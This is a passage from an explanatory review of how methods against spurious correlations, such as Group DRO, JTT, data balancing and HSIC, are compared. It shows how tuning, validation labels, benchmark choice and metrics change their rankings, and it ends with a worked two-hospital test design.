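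The right length also depends on the prompt. Lamparth and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Bu and colleagues in which balancing the training data by length and using a separate length head each more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where raters wanted a longer answer. Bu and colleagues' own method keeps the length head and learns how much weight to give it for each prompt. In their test, a judge preferred the resulting answers in 37% of comparisons and an ordinary model's answers in 28%, although the new answers were shorter on average.

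## How the design of a comparison changes the ranking

The same method can rank near the top of one comparison and near the bottom of another. Group DRO did no better than ordinary training in the toolkit benchmark, but it had the best worst-group accuracy of any method on one of the hospital-tint datasets that Delzer and Bender built. Rankings differ partly because tasks differ, but they also depend on how researchers choose each method's settings, which labels they let it use, what they test it on and what they measure.

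### Labels that enter through the tuning

Every method has settings, such as the strength of a penalty or the time to stop training, that researchers must use data to choose. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) showed early on how much this choice matters. It compared nine methods, including ordinary training, IRM and Group DRO, on seven image datasets that each cover several domains, such as photographs and cartoons. Each method was trained with 20 random combinations of settings, and the paper tested three rules for choosing among the trained models. No method beat the average accuracy of ordinary training by more than a point under any of the rules.

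On coloured digits, though, whether IRM looked useful depended on which data were used to choose each method's settings. With held-out data from the training domains, IRM scored 51.8% and ordinary training 52.0%. Using data from the test domain instead raised IRM to 70.2% and ordinary training to 58.5%. Nobody has such data for a new domain, so Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call a method incomplete until its developers specify how to choose its settings.

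Methods that guess the groups have a similar weakness, because their developers usually choose settings on a validation set with attribute labels. *Unsupervised Concept Discovery Mitigates Spurious Correlations* (Arefin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports results on the blond-hair task with and without those labels. With them, worst-group accuracy was 81.5% for JTT and 77.2% for LfF. Selecting models by average validation accuracy instead lowered these figures to 40.6% and 24.4%, both below the 47.7% of ordinary training.

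Some methods did not collapse without validation labels. Arefin and colleagues' own method, CoBalT, sorts regions of each image into recurring visual concepts, such as water or trees, and trains a classifier on a sample that represents these concepts evenly. It scored 88.0% with validation labels and 81.1% without them. *MaskTune* (Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues, 2022) hides the parts of each image that a trained model relied on, then trains the model for one more pass through the data. It scored 78.0% without validation labels.

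Arefin and colleagues took the figures for the older methods from Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues. The average accuracies listed beside them are odd. LfF's average accuracy is 85.1% with or without validation labels, although choosing models by average accuracy should have raised it towards the 94.9% that ordinary training reaches. The table may combine results from different runs.

But two other studies support the main finding. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Youbi Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) tested every method with 50 random combinations of settings and ran each combination five times. The table shows worst-group accuracy averaged over the blond-hair task, Waterbirds, MNLI and CivilComments.

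| Method | Validation labels choose the model | Average accuracy chooses the model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 73.5% | 57.9% |
| JTT | 74.1% | 54.4% |
| Balancing the labels only, by resampling | 76.2% | 63.1% |
| Joint balancing, by resampling | 78.4% | 61.2% |
| Joint balancing, by discarding examples | 78.8% | 68.4% |
| Group DRO | 80.5% | 65.6% |

Without validation labels, JTT falls from just above ordinary training to 3.5 points below it, and Group DRO loses its lead to joint balancing. Discarding examples holds up best, probably because its results are stable over long training, so the stopping time matters less.

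Yang and colleagues withheld attribute labels from both training and validation, and chose models by accuracy on the worst class. On the blond-hair task, ordinary training scored 57.6%, LfF 53.0% and JTT 48.3%. Yet they are more optimistic about doing without attribute labels in validation. Averaged over their datasets, choosing models by the worst class instead of the worst group lowered each method's score by less than two points. Uneven label counts may partly explain this small drop. Only 15% of the people in the blond-hair training data are blond, so choosing by worst-class accuracy helps reject models that do well on average but poorly on blond people. It doesn't help in this way on the two-hospital task, where both labels are equally common.

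### Giving every method the same chance

*Different Horses for Different Courses* (Ganesh, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) examines whether tuning changes a ranking of bias mitigation methods. An earlier benchmark had tested seven methods with a single combination of settings and concluded that a penalty called HSIC offered the best trade-off between accuracy and fairness. Ganesh and colleagues reused the benchmark's code, methods and seven tabular datasets, but tried seven combinations of batch size, learning rate and network size on each dataset, with three strengths of each method and different random seeds.

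On the Adult census dataset, no method was consistently best, and two other methods matched or beat HSIC under some settings. HSIC, which estimates dependence by comparing pairs of examples within a batch, did less well on small datasets with small batches. With large batches and a high learning rate, most methods that had done well elsewhere failed to converge, while two adversarial methods that had not stood out before scored well on fairness. When Ganesh and colleagues kept only the best runs of each method, several methods were about equally good on almost every dataset.

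The researchers judged this from plots, and they selected the best runs across random seeds as well as settings, so luck may have made the methods look more alike. The study shows that tuning can make one deconfounding method look better than the others. It doesn't compare these methods with general robustness training, because all seven try to reduce the influence of a named attribute.

When methods are this close, training time and the consistency of predictions can be reasons to choose one over another. On one large census dataset, HSIC took about ten minutes to train and a simpler penalty took seven. On Adult, Ganesh and colleagues also measured the share of people who would get a different prediction from another model of similar accuracy. It was 17% with ordinary training, 28% with HSIC and 47% with one of the adversarial methods.

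Ordinary training also needs tuning, and its reported results vary widely. Its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds is 57.3% in Kumar's *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026), 62.6% in Arefin and colleagues, 69.1% in Yang and colleagues, and 85.5% in Youbi Idrissi and colleagues. Rebalancing the data with true group labels reached 85.8% in Kumar's experiment and 89.1% in Youbi Idrissi and colleagues'. Much the same correction therefore appears to add 28.5 points in one paper and 3.6 in the other, mostly because the baselines differ.

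Copying results from other papers adds to the problem. Park and colleagues took the Waterbirds and blond-hair figures for two recent methods, PDE and ElRep, from earlier papers, and both methods beat ordinary training by 20 to 29 points on those datasets. Park and colleagues did not copy the figures for MetaShift, a set of cat and dog photographs, where the two methods scored 78.1% and 72.1%, below the 82.6% of ordinary training. We can't tell from the table whether the methods don't suit MetaShift or had less tuning there.

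Giving each method the same number of tuning attempts does not ensure a fair comparison if the validation set is tiny. *ShakyPrepend* (2026) compares tuning by worst-group loss with tuning by overall loss when there are many groups at once. Tuning by worst-group loss improved worst-group performance with 26,000 training examples, but it was unreliable with 260, where at least one method ended up with a higher worst-group loss than when tuned by overall loss.

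### Benchmarks that measure different things

Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, found that the ranking of methods can reverse between datasets. They reanalysed the results of Yang and colleagues, in which DFR is the best method on Waterbirds but the second worst on NICO++, a collection of photographs of objects in different contexts.

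They propose that a valid benchmark should meet three conditions. Ordinary training should do much worse on some groups than on others, different methods should get different scores, and benchmarks with similar difficulty due to the spurious correlation should rank methods similarly. They measure that difficulty by

K = log [P(Y | X, reweighted model) / P(Y | X, ordinary model)],

where X and Y are the inputs and labels of the worst test group. A high K means that reweighting the groups makes a model much better at predicting the labels in the worst group. It is 2.39 for the blond-hair task, 1.32 for Waterbirds and −0.47 for NICO++. The disagreement between Waterbirds and NICO++ is therefore unsurprising, since Yang and colleagues don't classify NICO++ as containing a spurious correlation at all.

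MNLI, which many studies use to test robustness to negation words, met the first two conditions but not the third. Its K is −0.15. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues found negation words in only 7% of its training pairs, which limits how much a model can gain from them. But the K value is weaker evidence against MNLI than it appears, because Bell and colleagues say that K is not comparable between image and text models, which leaves only one other text dataset to compare MNLI with.

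Including MNLI can change how two methods rank. Across the four datasets used by Youbi Idrissi and colleagues, Group DRO averages 80.5%, while joint balancing by discarding examples averages 78.8%. Without MNLI, Group DRO trails, 81.3% to 82.2%.

Bell and colleagues suggest that a team with a new dataset should compute the dataset's K and choose the method that did best on the benchmark with the closest K. This advice gave the best or joint best of three choices on five of the eight datasets they tested. But averaged over all eight, the methods it selected had a worst-group accuracy of 71.8%, compared with 72.3% for always using simple resampling and 71.5% for always using Group DRO. Computing K also requires attribute labels, so a team without them can't follow the advice.

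### Three questions that need different comparisons

To find out whether a mechanism helps, researchers have to give every method the same attribute labels for training and validation, so that the methods differ only in how they use them. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues compared joint balancing and Group DRO this way and found no statistically significant difference except on MNLI. Comparing Group DRO with JTT would not isolate the effect of the mechanism, because the two methods also differ in the attribute labels they use for training.

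To find out whether the labels help, researchers have to keep the mechanism the same and vary only the labels. Kumar's experiment on Waterbirds does this. After ordinary training, he applies a fixed perturbation to each training image. Predictions for images that fit the shortcut tend to stay the same because the network classifies them by a shared rule, while predictions for the exceptions, which the network has fitted one by one, change far more often. Rebalancing with the exceptions found this way gave a worst-group accuracy of 80.8%, five points lower than the 85.8% reached with true group labels. Delzer and Bender's comparison of true and inferred labels has the same design.

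The results of Youbi Idrissi and colleagues also show the separate effects of training labels and validation labels. Ordinary training with neither scored 57.9%. Adding only training labels, and using them to discard examples, raised this to 68.4%. Adding only validation labels raised it to 73.5%, and using both raised it to 78.8%. Validation labels therefore helped more, although there are usually far fewer of them. The blond-hair task, for example, has 19,867 validation images and 162,770 training images.

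A team choosing a method to use has to consider how long it takes to label the confound. In the two-hospital task, each record already lists the hospital. Suppose the team also suspects that its model relies on whether doctors dictated or typed a note, and checking this takes a person one minute per note. Checking all 2,000 training notes would take about 33 hours. DFR could work with 50 notes for each combination of label and input method. If only one in five positive notes is typed and one in five negative notes is dictated, finding enough of them would mean checking about 500 notes, which would take about eight hours.

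### Named and hidden attributes

The choice of test attribute alone can reverse a ranking. In the earlier example with dictated and typed notes, ordinary training produces a classifier that follows the majority of three clues, while balancing by hospital produces one that follows dictation alone. The table shows each classifier's accuracy when only one of the two associations reverses.

| Classifier | Training conditions | Hospital prevalences swapped | Dictation rates swapped |
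|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 88% | 67% | 67% |
| Balanced by hospital | 80% | 80% | 20% |
| Follows the medical evidence only | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Balancing ranks first on a test that changes only the hospital, ahead even of the classifier that uses only medical evidence, but last on a test that changes only dictation. A general method that led the model to the medical evidence would therefore lose to balancing on the hospital test and win on the dictation test. The choice of test biases published comparisons in the same way, which helps explain why several methods in the study by Shrestha and colleagues did well on the blond-hair task but badly on digits with seven biases.

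Even the blond-hair task may have more than one shortcut. In *Out of Spuriousity*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2024) examined how an ordinary hair-colour classifier arranges photographs in its representation. Gender lined up with hair colour, but among people who were not blond, those with beards and those who were young also formed separate clusters. The classifier may not use beards or age to predict hair colour, but a test that covers only gender would not show whether it does. Le and colleagues therefore test their method on several attributes. Other researchers could do the same with little extra work by withholding some of a dataset's existing labels until the final test.

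### What to measure

No single measure identifies a good classifier. The next table compares three simple rules for the original two-hospital task, without dictation.

| Measure | Follows the hospital | Follows the evidence | Always says "positive" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at the training prevalences | 80% | 75% | 50% |
| Accuracy with the prevalences swapped | 20% | 75% | 50% |
| Worst-group accuracy | 0% | 75% | 0% |
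| Predictions that change if the hospital changes | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Accuracy at guessing the hospital from the prediction, balanced data | 100% | 50% | 50% |

A classifier that has learned nothing scores perfectly on both measures of dependence on the hospital and has the same worst-group accuracy as the hospital rule. Researchers therefore need to report both accuracy and dependence.

Which rule is more accurate depends on the shift at which they are tested. The hospital rule is more accurate than the evidence rule at the training value of α = 4, equally accurate at α = 3 and less accurate at every lower value. Plotting accuracy against α shows where the ranking changes. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) shows how testing only one extreme can mislead. In its experiments, methods designed to generalize to new domains beat ordinary training significantly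 only when the spurious correlation was extreme, and even then they did much worse than a model trained without the correlation.

The curve also shows that the evidence rule loses five points of accuracy here when there is no shift. When the prevalences can only stay the same or swap completely, the evidence rule has the higher expected accuracy only if the chance of a swap is above one in twelve.

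A model can have high worst-group accuracy and still produce many false positives. Yang and colleagues found that models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision (precision is the share of a model's positive predictions that are correct). The blond-hair training data contain 1,387 blond men and 66,874 other men. A classifier that correctly labels 90% of each group identifies 1,248 of the blond men but also labels 6,687 other men as blond, so only 16% of the men it labels blond are blond.

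The most direct way to measure a model's reliance on a confound is to change the confound and see whether the prediction changes, but the edit may also change something else. For example, rewriting a note in hospital B's template might make it shorter. *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks* (2025) finds that features other than gender distort measured gender bias in models that handle images and text. It recommends reporting each bias score with a measure of how much the results change when researchers perturb those other features.

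Whether an attacker can recover the hospital from a model's representation is useful mainly for diagnosis, since the classifier may ignore that information.

### A fair test for the two hospitals

A fair comparison for this task can use the 2,000 training notes, with dictation as the hidden attribute. The team also collects 1,000 validation notes with the same associations and, for testing, 200 notes for each of the eight combinations of label, hospital and dictation. It can then reweight these combinations to match any prevalence or dictation rate. With 200 notes per combination, an accuracy of 75% within one combination has a standard error of about three percentage points.

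| Method | Attribute labels in training | Reason for including it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on all 2,000 notes | None | Baseline |
| Ordinary training on 800 random notes | None | Shows the effect of having less data |
| Joint balancing by discarding, 800 notes | Hospital | Simplest use of the labels |
| The same balancing with hospitals guessed by clustering | None | Shows what the true labels add |
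| Group DRO over the four groups | Hospital | Same labels, different mechanism |
| Conditional MMD penalty | Hospital | Same labels, aims at independence |
| JTT | None | General method that guesses which notes to upweight |
| Joint balancing of hospital and dictation, by resampling | Both | Reference with information the others lack |

Every method starts from the same pretrained network. The team tries 50 random combinations of settings for each method and trains the best one with five random seeds. It chooses each method's model twice, once by accuracy in the worst of the four label-hospital groups and once by average accuracy, without hospital labels. Before looking at any test results, the team writes down the range of α it expects in use.

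It then measures accuracy at the training prevalences and for α from 1/4 to 4, as well as worst-group accuracy and precision. It also rewrites test notes in the other hospital's template and records how much the predicted probabilities change. Finally, it swaps the dictation rates and tests every model on notes from a third hospital, C.

| Possible result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Balancing, Group DRO and the penalty are equally accurate at every α | With these labels the mechanism matters little, and the team can take the cheapest |
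| Balancing with true hospitals beats balancing with guessed ones | The gap is the value of recording the hospital for training |
| JTT beats ordinary training only when hospital labels choose the model | Its advantage depends on validation labels, so their cost counts |
| Balancing and ordinary training on 800 notes both rank patients within each hospital worse than ordinary training on 2,000 | Discarding notes, more than removing the hospital, caused the loss |
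| Accuracy is the same at every α, but rewriting the template moves the probabilities | The yes-or-no answers resist confounding shift, but the model still uses the hospital |
| Rewriting the template changes nothing, but accuracy falls when the dictation rates swap | Deconfounding worked, but the model relies on a shortcut that nobody named |
| Accuracy survives both swaps but falls at hospital C | The model relies on something else that changed, or the evidence itself is weaker at C |
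| Ordinary training is the most accurate throughout the expected range of α | A team that cares only about accuracy has no reason to correct for the hospital |
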